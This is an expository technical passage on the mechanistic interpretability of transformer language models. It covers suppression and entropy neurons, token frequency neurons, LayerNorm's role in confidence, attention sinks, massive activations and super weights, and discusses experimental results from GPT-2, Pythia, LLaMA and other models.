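|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 80% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Something else | 20% | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The neuron makes the prediction worse four times out of five, but it still lowers the average loss because confident mistakes add so much to it. If the contexts where the neuron fires make up 1% of all positions, and years are the next token 0.1% of the time elsewhere, the neuron fires before 89% of years and only 0.2% of other tokens.

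One could test this explanation by ablating the neurons that suppress years and running the model on held-out text. If the explanation is right, the model should then give years more probability than their frequency justifies. Lad and colleagues provide weaker evidence that in some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens prediction rises in the final layers, as it would if those layers reduced overconfidence. Other late components could have the same effect.

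### The ensemble hypothesis

GPT-2 medium has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these work as an ensemble, in which each neuron gives a noisy estimate of whether, say, a year comes next, and the sum is more reliable than any one of them. For $n$ estimates whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the average error is

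$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten neurons, the variance falls to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more neurons cannot bring it below half. The hypothesis therefore requires errors that are at least partly independent.

Lad and colleagues collected texts in which the next token was the word ending "ing" and an equal number in which it was not, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. Probes on groups of neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron, and some were more accurate than the model itself.

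This fits the hypothesis but only weakly supports it. Combining several informative measurements usually improves a classifier, whether or not the model combines them in the same way. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the probe only distinguished between two equally common answers, while the model predicted from its whole vocabulary.

A better test would ablate these neurons singly and in groups of different sizes. If they form an ensemble, removing one should make the estimates slightly noisier in all contexts where years are plausible, and removing more should make them steadily worse. If removing one neuron affects only citations and removing another affects only birth dates, the neurons specialize in different contexts. It would also count against the ensemble hypothesis if the neurons all made the same errors, or if one neuron accounted for nearly all of the effect.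 The last MLP layer suits this test because removing one of its neurons doesn't change the activations of the others, although it can still change the final LayerNorm's scaling.

### Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, describes another way neurons might work together, in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh ran the model on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the best linear approximation to the layer's output. The approximation's error at each token measures how much the layer's nonlinearity matters there.

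Seven of the layer's 3,072 neurons fired on 75–99% of the quarter of tokens with the smallest errors, but on only 16–26% of the 5% with the largest. (Firing here means an activation above 0.1.) Balogh calls these the consensus neurons. One neuron, number 2123, did the reverse, firing on 0.4% of the first group and 81% of the second. Balogh calls it the exception handler and reports that it fires when the consensus breaks down:

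| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Perplexity increase without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The last column comes from zeroing the whole MLP layer. Zeroing only neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. The neuron therefore indicates when the layer matters but doesn't control it, so it doesn't qualify as a minimal circuit.

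The mutual exclusivity that Balogh reports between neuron 2123 and each consensus neuron is weaker evidence than it looks. The pairs score 93–98%, meaning that the two neurons rarely fire together relative to how often at least one fires. But two independent neurons that fire on 11.3% and 78.3% of tokens, like neuron 2123 and one of the seven consensus neurons, would score 89%. In Balogh's control, 220 of 1,000 random sets of neurons with roughly similar firing rates were more exclusive than the real set.

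None of the random sets matched the drop from 94.7% to 0.5%, and the largest drop among them was 53.5 percentage points. However, Balogh had picked the real neurons from the whole layer because their firing rates changed most with the size of the error, in opposite directions, so some of this relation follows from the selection. A fairer control would be to run the same search in other networks. Balogh instead looked at neuron 2123 in an untrained model and in GPT-2 Medium and Large. That number refers to an unrelated neuron in each model, so these tests don't show whether those models have such a structure.

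At full consensus, the layer lowers the correct token's probability on average, and Balogh concludes that it does slightly more harm than good there. But removing it raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer is still useful at full consensus by the measure used in training. The example with years shows how both can be true, since the suppression neuron lowers the average probability of the actual outcome from 0.77 to 0.68 but improves the loss.

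Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, expands the exception handler to 20 neurons in three groups:

| Group | Neurons | Described role | Share of output norm | Perplexity change when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | promote function words such as "the" and "and" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | suppress wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks | 4% | −0.3% |

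The differentiators matter more than the core despite their smaller output, which fits the view that suppression is important in the last layer. Still, zeroing all 20 neurons raised perplexity by only 2.1%, compared with 16.9% for the whole layer in the first paper, so most of the layer's contribution must come from its other neurons.

The two papers also report different firing rates for neuron 2123. The first finds that its activation exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens, while the second reports that it fires on 70.9%. This is probably because the second paper ignores the activation's sign, so it also counts the small negative values that GELU produces. Under this looser rule, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often when neuron 2123 fires as when it doesn't. GELU never falls below −0.17, so ignoring the sign can't explain why the activation exceeds 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in one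 paper and 11.3% in the other. Both papers use the same model and the same collection of Wikipedia text, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

### Limits of reading through the unembedding

The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ is much less informative for early neurons. Balogh compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which applies a trained linear correction for each layer before unembedding. After GPT-2 Small's first block, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. These rates were 8.6% and 16.2% after the sixth block, and both were 39.0% after the last. The early stream therefore contains information about the next token in directions that the unembedding doesn't map to the right tokens. An early neuron that writes in those directions can seem to have no clear effect on the vocabulary.

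For this reason, Avrahamy and colleagues focused on layers 18 and 22 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. For early neurons, the embedding matrix can be a better guide. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that fires on "Thailand" and whose output weights match that word's embedding. Such a neuron probably adds information about the current token for later layers to use.

Even in the last layer, the product leaves out LayerNorm's divisor $s$. Skew and kurtosis don't depend on $s$, so a neuron's classification as a prediction or suppression neuron is the same whatever the value of $s$. But they don't depend on the length of the output weights either, so a neuron can be classified as either type even if it hardly changes any probability on real text.

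## How can a neuron change a model's confidence but not its top prediction?

Gurnee and colleagues found a puzzling neuron among those with the largest weight norms in GPT-2 medium. Neuron 23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, the last layer when counting from zero) has the 15th largest norm of the model's 98,304 neurons. But its logit effects vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron, so it hardly raises or lowers any token relative to the rest. It also can't act through later heads or neurons, because it is in the last layer, yet weight decay hasn't shrunk its weights.

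The neuron can change the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. Its output makes the residual stream longer, LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, and all the logits move closer together. The prediction becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens stays almost the same. This is why Gurnee and colleagues call it an entropy neuron.

### How the logits shrink together

Suppose the centred residual stream after the last block is $u + n$, where $n$ lies in directions that the unembedding ignores and $u$ is everything else. With $d$ dimensions, and leaving out LayerNorm's small constant $\epsilon$,

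$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U(u+n)}{s} \approx \frac{W_U\,u}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}{d}}$$

Adding to $n$ doesn't change the numerator, but it increases $s$. If $s$ doubles, every logit halves:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token comes next | Loss if the third comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
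| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

Entropy almost doubles, while the first token remains the most likely and the third the least likely. Entropy here is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Raising the temperature has the same effect. Temperature is a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number before sampling. A user normally picks one temperature for a whole text, whereas an entropy neuron's effect varies from token to token with its activation.

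The formula also suggests why such a neuron needs a large norm. If its output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The neuron then has to add a vector 46% as long as the stream to increase $s$ by 10%, and one 1.7 times as long as the stream to double $s$.

The order of the tokens can still change, because GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after the division, which gives each logit a fixed part that doesn't shrink. If the rest of each logit shrinks enough, the fixed part can change which token comes first.

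### A partner with the opposite effect

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at high values, LayerNorm's divisor and the output entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. The loss fell when the model had been too confident and rose when it had not been confident enough.

They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier. It also has a large norm, and its output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to those of neuron 23.945 (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the average entropy, so they call it an anti-entropy neuron. GPT-2 small has an even more striking pair of this kind.

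It may seem odd that adding a vector can make the stream shorter. This happens when the stream already has a component in the opposite direction. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 2:

| Stream's component along the neuron's output | New length | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 2% smaller |
| 5 | 11.1 | 10% smaller |
| −5 | 9.2 | 9% larger |

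An existing component also makes entropy neurons far more effective, as the second row shows. Such components seem to be common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that a substantial part of the stream's length lies in directions the unembedding almost ignores.

Gurnee and colleagues add a caveat. In some cases, raising the activation of their entropy neuron lowered the entropy, which suggests to them that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Shrinking the logits can't do this by itself. If one multiplies a fixed set of logits $z$ by a positive number $b$, the entropy changes at the rate

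$$\frac{dH}{db} = -b\,\text{Var}_p(z)$$

where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance under the model's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, so a smaller $b$ never lowers the entropy. One possible explanation is that the stream pointed the other way in those cases, as in the table's last row, so that a higher activation made it shorter. Measuring the divisor in the same cases would test this.

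### Directions that the unembedding ignores

Stolfo and colleagues worked out where in the residual stream these neurons write. To find candidates, they looked for neurons in the last layer with a large norm and a low value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_U^t \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^t \rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}\right)$$

Here $w_U^t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine between the neuron's output weights and that row. Dividing by the lengths means that a neuron can't get a low score just by having small weights.

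They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small this way. Such neurons are surprising because the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. A matrix of this shape can give every direction some effect, so it need not have a null space, which is the set of directions that a matrix maps to zero.

In GPT-2 Small, the 768 singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero at around number 755. Moving the residual stream along any of the dozen or so singular directions with near-zero values therefore barely changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions the effective null space, and all six neurons write almost entirely into it.

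They measure this with the share of a neuron's output length that lies in the effective null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values. With 12 of 768 directions, a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.12.

The cutoff for the null space is partly arbitrary. *Context Copying Modulation* counts 40 directions in GPT-2 Small instead of 12. The singular values fall steeply but don't reach exactly zero, so an entropy neuron always has some direct effect on the logits too.

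Dropout may be one reason for the null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly, which makes some directions unnecessary. The comparison covers only one pair of models and concerns the null space rather than the neurons that write to it.

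### How much of the effect goes through LayerNorm?

To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues ran each ablation twice. In both runs they set a neuron's activation to its mean, but in the second they kept LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. Let $x$ be the centred stream in the ordinary run and $x'$ the stream after the ablation, with divisors $s$ and $s'$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that results from unembedding a vector, then

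$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x'/s') - \mathcal{L}(x/s)\bigr|, \qquad \text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x'/s) - \mathcal{L}(x/s)\bigr|$$

The share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm is $1 - \text{direct}/\text{total}$. For example, if an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but only by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, the share is 80%. The averages use absolute values, so they measure how much a neuron affects the loss but not whether it helps.

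Freezing the divisor changed the effects of the 100 random neurons in this test very little, but it changed the effects of the six entropy neurons a lot. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small part of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest LayerNorm shares. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the weights alone predicted which neurons would depend on LayerNorm.

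The same pattern appears in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, so the pattern also holds for RMSNorm. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating the neurons with a large LayerNorm share changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the most likely token.

LayerNorm accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect on the loss remains when LayerNorm's divisor can't change, so "entropy neuron" describes them less accurately.

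### When lower confidence helps

Lower confidence reduces the loss only if the model would otherwise be too confident. In the example with three tokens, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.27 when the first token comes next and lowers it by 1.73 when the third does. If the second never comes next, halving lowers the average loss once the third comes next more than about 13% of the time, compared with the 1.6% probability it had in the original prediction.

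Stolfo and colleagues found this trade-off in neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest of the six. When they clipped its activation to the mean, the loss fell slightly where the model was right but rose sharply on some tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's firing reduced the loss. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, also lowered the entropy, which reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased it on incorrect ones.

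### Token frequency neurons

Another way to make a prediction more cautious is to move it towards how often each token occurs in text overall, which is a sensible default when the model can't predict the next token well from the context. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from this default. They used Pythia 410M because its training text was public, so they could count its token frequencies.

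They measured the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{freq}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{freq}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{freq}}(t)}{P_{\text{model}}(t)}$$

The divergence between the model's predicted distribution and the token frequency distribution is zero when the two are identical. In Pythia 410M, it tends to be smaller when the prediction has higher entropy, so the model moves towards the token frequencies when it is uncertain.

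The relevant direction, $v_{\text{freq}}$, contains the log frequency of every token, minus the mean log frequency. Adding $0.1\,v_{\text{freq}}$ to the logits multiplies the ratio of a token's probability to that of a token 100 times rarer by $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.6. Subtracting it favours the rarer token by the same factor.

To find neurons that work this way, Stolfo and colleagues again compared two ablations. The first was an ordinary mean ablation. In the second, they restored the part of the logits that lies along $v_{\text{freq}}$:

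$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}} \rVert^2}\, v_{\text{freq}}$$

Here $l$ and $l'$ are the logits before and after the ablation. If restoring that part removes most of a neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron acts mainly by shifting probability between common and rare tokens. Several neurons in the last layer do this, and Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons. They also found some in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where the frequency direction accounted for up to about 60% of a neuron's effect. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons changed the distance from the token frequencies much more than these neurons did.

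Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons change the logits directly and by different amounts for different tokens. They can therefore change the top prediction if a common and a rare token have similar logits.

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M fires, the prediction moves closer to the token frequencies and the entropy rises, even though the neuron's output weights favour rare tokens over common ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. For example, if a group of common tokens makes up half of all text but the model gives it 80%, lowering the group's logits brings the prediction closer to the frequencies. Someone who saw only the weights would correctly conclude that the neuron suppresses common tokens, but would probably expect it to make the model more confident.

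### Repeated text

Repeated text is a good setting for studying confidence because a model can predict the second copy of a passage almost perfectly. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy. The average activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, more than those of any other neurons in the last layer.

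They then clipped each neuron in the second copy to its average from the first. For neuron 11.2378, this cut the entropy by up to 70%, so without clipping, the neuron makes the model considerably less certain about the repetition. Entropy is already low in repeated text, so the absolute change is smaller than it sounds. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so a neuron with the typical weights of an entropy neuron can also make the model more confident.

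Neuron 11.2123 appears to be the one Balogh calls the exception handler. If it mainly adjusts confidence, its tiny effect on perplexity would be less surprising, because the effects on right and wrong predictions partly cancel out in the average loss.

The results were similar in 1,000 web texts where a six-token sequence happened to occur twice, so they don't depend on artificially repeated text.

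Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads, which find the earlier copy and continue it, cause neuron 11.2378 to fire. They disabled a head by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing to contribute, and measured the neuron's activation. Disabling head 5.1 clearly lowered the activation. Disabling head 5.5 or 6.9 alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. For comparison, they disabled six heads from the same two layers that also attend mostly to the first token but don't perform induction.

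Induction heads therefore raise the model's confidence by copying the expected token, but they also activate a neuron that reduces that confidence. Several layers separate these heads from the neuron, and the experiment measures the heads' total effect on it, so it doesn't establish a direct connection. Stolfo and colleagues give only preliminary evidence that the neuron responds to a general signal that induction has taken place.

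### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made such models from GPT-2 by replacing LayerNorm's varying divisor with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing every divisor at once would have ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. As a control, they trained other copies of GPT-2 for the same additional amount with LayerNorm left in place.

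The models still worked well without LayerNorm. GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.764 on held-out web text, compared with 2.739 for the control. Longer training didn't close the gap, so the varying divisor seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

Baroni and colleagues then ranked the last layer's neurons by norm divided by LogitVar. The same three neurons came out on top in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. (They have different numbers from neuron 23.945 because Gurnee and colleagues used a separately trained replication.) The null space was also nearly unchanged. But the effects of ablating the three neurons were very different:

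| GPT-2 Medium | Effect of mean-ablating the three neurons |
|---|---|
| Original | entropy falls by over 3%, loss changes by 0.1% |
| Control with extra training | similar but weaker effect |
| Without LayerNorm | no measurable change in either |

Part of this result is mathematically guaranteed. If the unembedding ignores a direction and the divisor can't change, a last-layer neuron that writes only in that direction can't affect the prediction. Real entropy neurons also write partly outside the null space, and the experiment shows that the direct effect of this part is negligible in GPT-2 Medium. The neurons' unusual weights survived the extra training, but it lasted only 500 steps, probably too few for weight decay to remove them, so their survival doesn't mean that they still serve a purpose.

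The versions without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print the first figure as 0.0019, but their confidence interval shows that this is a misprint.)

Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Removing LayerNorm lowered the entropy by 12%, while ablating the three neurons in the original model lowered it by just over 3%. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. The fixed divisor also affects other components, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that this makes them worse at representing uncertainty.

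Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model, had the opposite effect from ablation in the smaller models. Their wording is confusing, however, because they say that confidence increased in GPT-2 XL, but the fall in entropy in the smaller models also means that confidence increased.

LayerNorm also matters for components other than entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small on the correct token's logit, both with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and with it frozen. The two measurements differed by 49% of the effect's average size. Estimating a head's effect from the unembedding alone can therefore be quite inaccurate.

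### Newer and larger models

Work on newer models suggests that the direction in the residual stream may matter more than the individual neurons. Sun and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned list. Using a cutoff of 0.2, they found that only 0.4% of latents in the last layer read mainly or partly from the ten directions with the smallest singular values, but most of these latents were active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

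Two of these latents have opposite directions, much like the paired neurons in GPT-2, and their combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction. Removing their direction from the residual stream lowered the entropy, but much less when Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm divisor. Other latents in the same space had almost no effect on entropy, so writing to that space isn't enough for a latent to control confidence. Some of these other latents may instead be related to attention sinks.

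*Context Copying Modulation* tested whether entropy neurons reduce copying from the prompt in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its prompts state something false and then repeat the beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory or output something else. The researchers mean-ablated a few entropy neurons in each model and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

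| Model | Answers that changed type | Answers of neither type that switched to copying | The same switch with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

In four of the five models, ablation made copying more common among answers that had been neither copied nor remembered. This fits the results on repeated text, but the effect is small. Answers from memory rarely changed to copied ones, and in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3 they did so less often than when random neurons were ablated.

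The experiment also measures changes in the models' top predictions. The models always chose the most likely token, so an answer could change only if a different token became the most likely. A neuron that only shrank the logits could not cause this, so the changed answers must come from something else these neurons do, such as their remaining direct effect.

The link between entropy neurons and induction heads is clearer in larger instruction-tuned models. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answer questions from a supplied document. It covered six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the researchers ablated entropy neurons in three. Ablating the five strongest induction heads usually lowered the activity of the entropy neurons, while ablating five random heads made almost no difference. Ablating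 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. However, the researchers didn't match the random neurons to the entropy neurons by norm.

Ablating the induction heads raised the overall entropy on correct answers that relied heavily on induction. These heads therefore add more confidence by copying than the entropy neurons remove.

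Kuleshova and colleagues argue that entropy neurons make entropy a poor way to detect hallucinations, because a correct answer copied from the document can still look uncertain. They propose multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, which often detects unsupported answers better than entropy alone. But inactive induction heads are themselves a sign of hallucination, so the improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons caused the original problem.

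Instruction tuning often changes how confident a model is, and entropy neurons are an obvious candidate for the cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* selected ten such neurons in each of several Llama and Mistral models and found that 8 to 10 of them were the same before and after tuning, with nearly identical norms and LogitVar. It concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. This conclusion is too strong, because the comparison covers only output weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less often after tuning.

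Entropy neurons also have no established connection with the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "I'm 90% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that research on these neurons concerns output token probabilities rather than how a model represents its confidence while it produces an answer. A neuron that flattens the next-token distribution could reduce the probability of "90" without lowering the number the model states.

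## How can a neuron switch an attention head off?

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Its output can still be close to zero if most of its attention goes to a token whose value output is close to zero. A neuron that turns the head's query towards that token's key therefore reduces the information the head moves from other tokens.

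The token is usually BOS. For the heads in GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues calculated $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$, the vector that a head would write if it attended only to BOS. In the median head, its norm was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. If BOS receives a share $A$ of the attention, the head's output is

$$o_d = A\,W_O v_{\text{BOS}} + (1-A)\,c_d$$

where $c_d$ is the average output from the other tokens, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. At $A = 0.95$, the second term has shrunk to 5% of its full size. The BOS term then has a length of about 0.95/19.4, which is another 5% of a typical token's output. So the head never switches off completely, and about half of what it still writes is a constant that has nothing to do with the text.

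The idea of a resting head is older than this work. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator token. The paper estimates that changing the amount of attention to that token would hardly affect BERT's output.

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention but supplies little information. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement that almost 80% of all attention in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 goes to BOS. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads with high average attention to BOS had little effect, as one would expect if those heads were inactive. But an average can hide rare, important activity, because a head that is inactive on 99 tokens out of 100 still gets a high score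 even if its output on the other token is essential.

### How weights create a sink

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traced the origin of sinks in LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, gated neurons and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Papers on gated models refer to the matrices of gate weights, linear input weights and output weights as the gate, up and down projections.

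The process starts in the second layer's MLP, where very large gate and up weights drive a few neurons to activations up to a thousand times the average, mainly on the first token of the text. These neurons' output weights are extreme for dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, so the neurons write enormous values there that persist through most of the model.

In the third layer, the queries and keys of the affected tokens align in two of the head's internal dimensions (58 and 122), which gives these tokens very high attention scores. Their value vectors are comparatively small, so they add little to the head's output. An and colleagues found this combination in most heads and layers. In the last layers, the MLPs cancel the outliers by adding values of the opposite sign in the outliers' dimensions.

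An and colleagues attribute the extreme activations partly to the Swish nonlinearity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a more precise explanation. On these tokens, Swish returns its input almost unchanged, so a neuron's activation is close to $(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$. The neurons' two input vectors also point in nearly the same direction, which makes the activation roughly proportional to the square of a single dot product. Adding up all neurons, the layer's output in an affected dimension $k$ is about

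$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large number set by the weights. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so $(s \cdot x)^2$ equals 4,096 times the squared cosine between the two vectors. A typical random cosine of 1/64 gives 1, while a cosine of 0.9 gives over 3,300. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for every affected dimension, so they all reach extreme values together and in almost fixed proportions.

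The first token triggers this because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced extreme values. Position therefore matters much more than which token is there. However, *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B, in an example without a BOS token, had its extreme values at the first full stop. Adding BOS moved them to the start.

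GPT-2's neurons aren't gated, so this squaring can't happen in the same way. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GELU neurons instead of gated ones, it developed even more sinks, and extreme values of about the same size. In GPT-2 medium, the many large-norm neurons that fire on BOS may have the same function as the early neurons in LLaMA2-7B, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this.

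### Why the sink's key hardly varies

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values in the residual stream "massive activations". They roughly define them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

The two extreme values alone give the sink token's residual stream a length of about 2,970, so RMSNorm divides each coordinate by 2,970/64, or about 46. The two extreme coordinates become 55 and −32, and a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Nearly all information about which token it was disappears, so the key that a head computes from this input is almost a fixed combination of two columns of $W_K$. A neuron at any later position can raise attention to the sink by writing a vector that the head turns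 into a query aligned with this key.

Cancelling the values near the end also makes sense, because otherwise the final RMSNorm would divide all the affected token's logits by the same large number. Entropy neurons have a milder version of this effect.

### Removing super weights and massive activations

A single parameter can be essential to this process. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one weight can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are outlier entries in the down projection, so each is one coordinate of one neuron's output weights.

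*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test in ten models. It confirmed that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend on their super weights, as do other models from the original study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, the researchers removed weights chosen by size alone, which did no harm. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size isn't enough to identify a super weight. A weight's contribution to the stream also depends on its neuron's activation. A weight of 0.83 contributes 830 if the activation is 1,000, but a weight of 1.20 contributes only 1.20 if the activation is 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it could therefore still have super weights elsewhere.

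Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations directly, at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, this affects at most four numbers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | Accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
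| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The result for the mean shows that these two models need the massive activations only as constants, and that the small variations between texts don't matter.

The collapse at zero is harder to interpret because the ablation also changes the normalisation. Without the extreme values, RMSNorm divides by a much smaller number, so the token's other coordinates become roughly a hundred times larger in the input to the next layer. The token then has an ordinary key and probably a much less suitable value vector, of a kind the later heads were not trained on. A later study, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that suppressing massive activations isn't harmful in every model, according to *Transformer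 MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026).

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers removed three experts, out of 6,144, that produced extreme activations. The attention sinks collapsed, and the model wrote repetitive, uninformative text.

### Outlier dimensions in the attention weights

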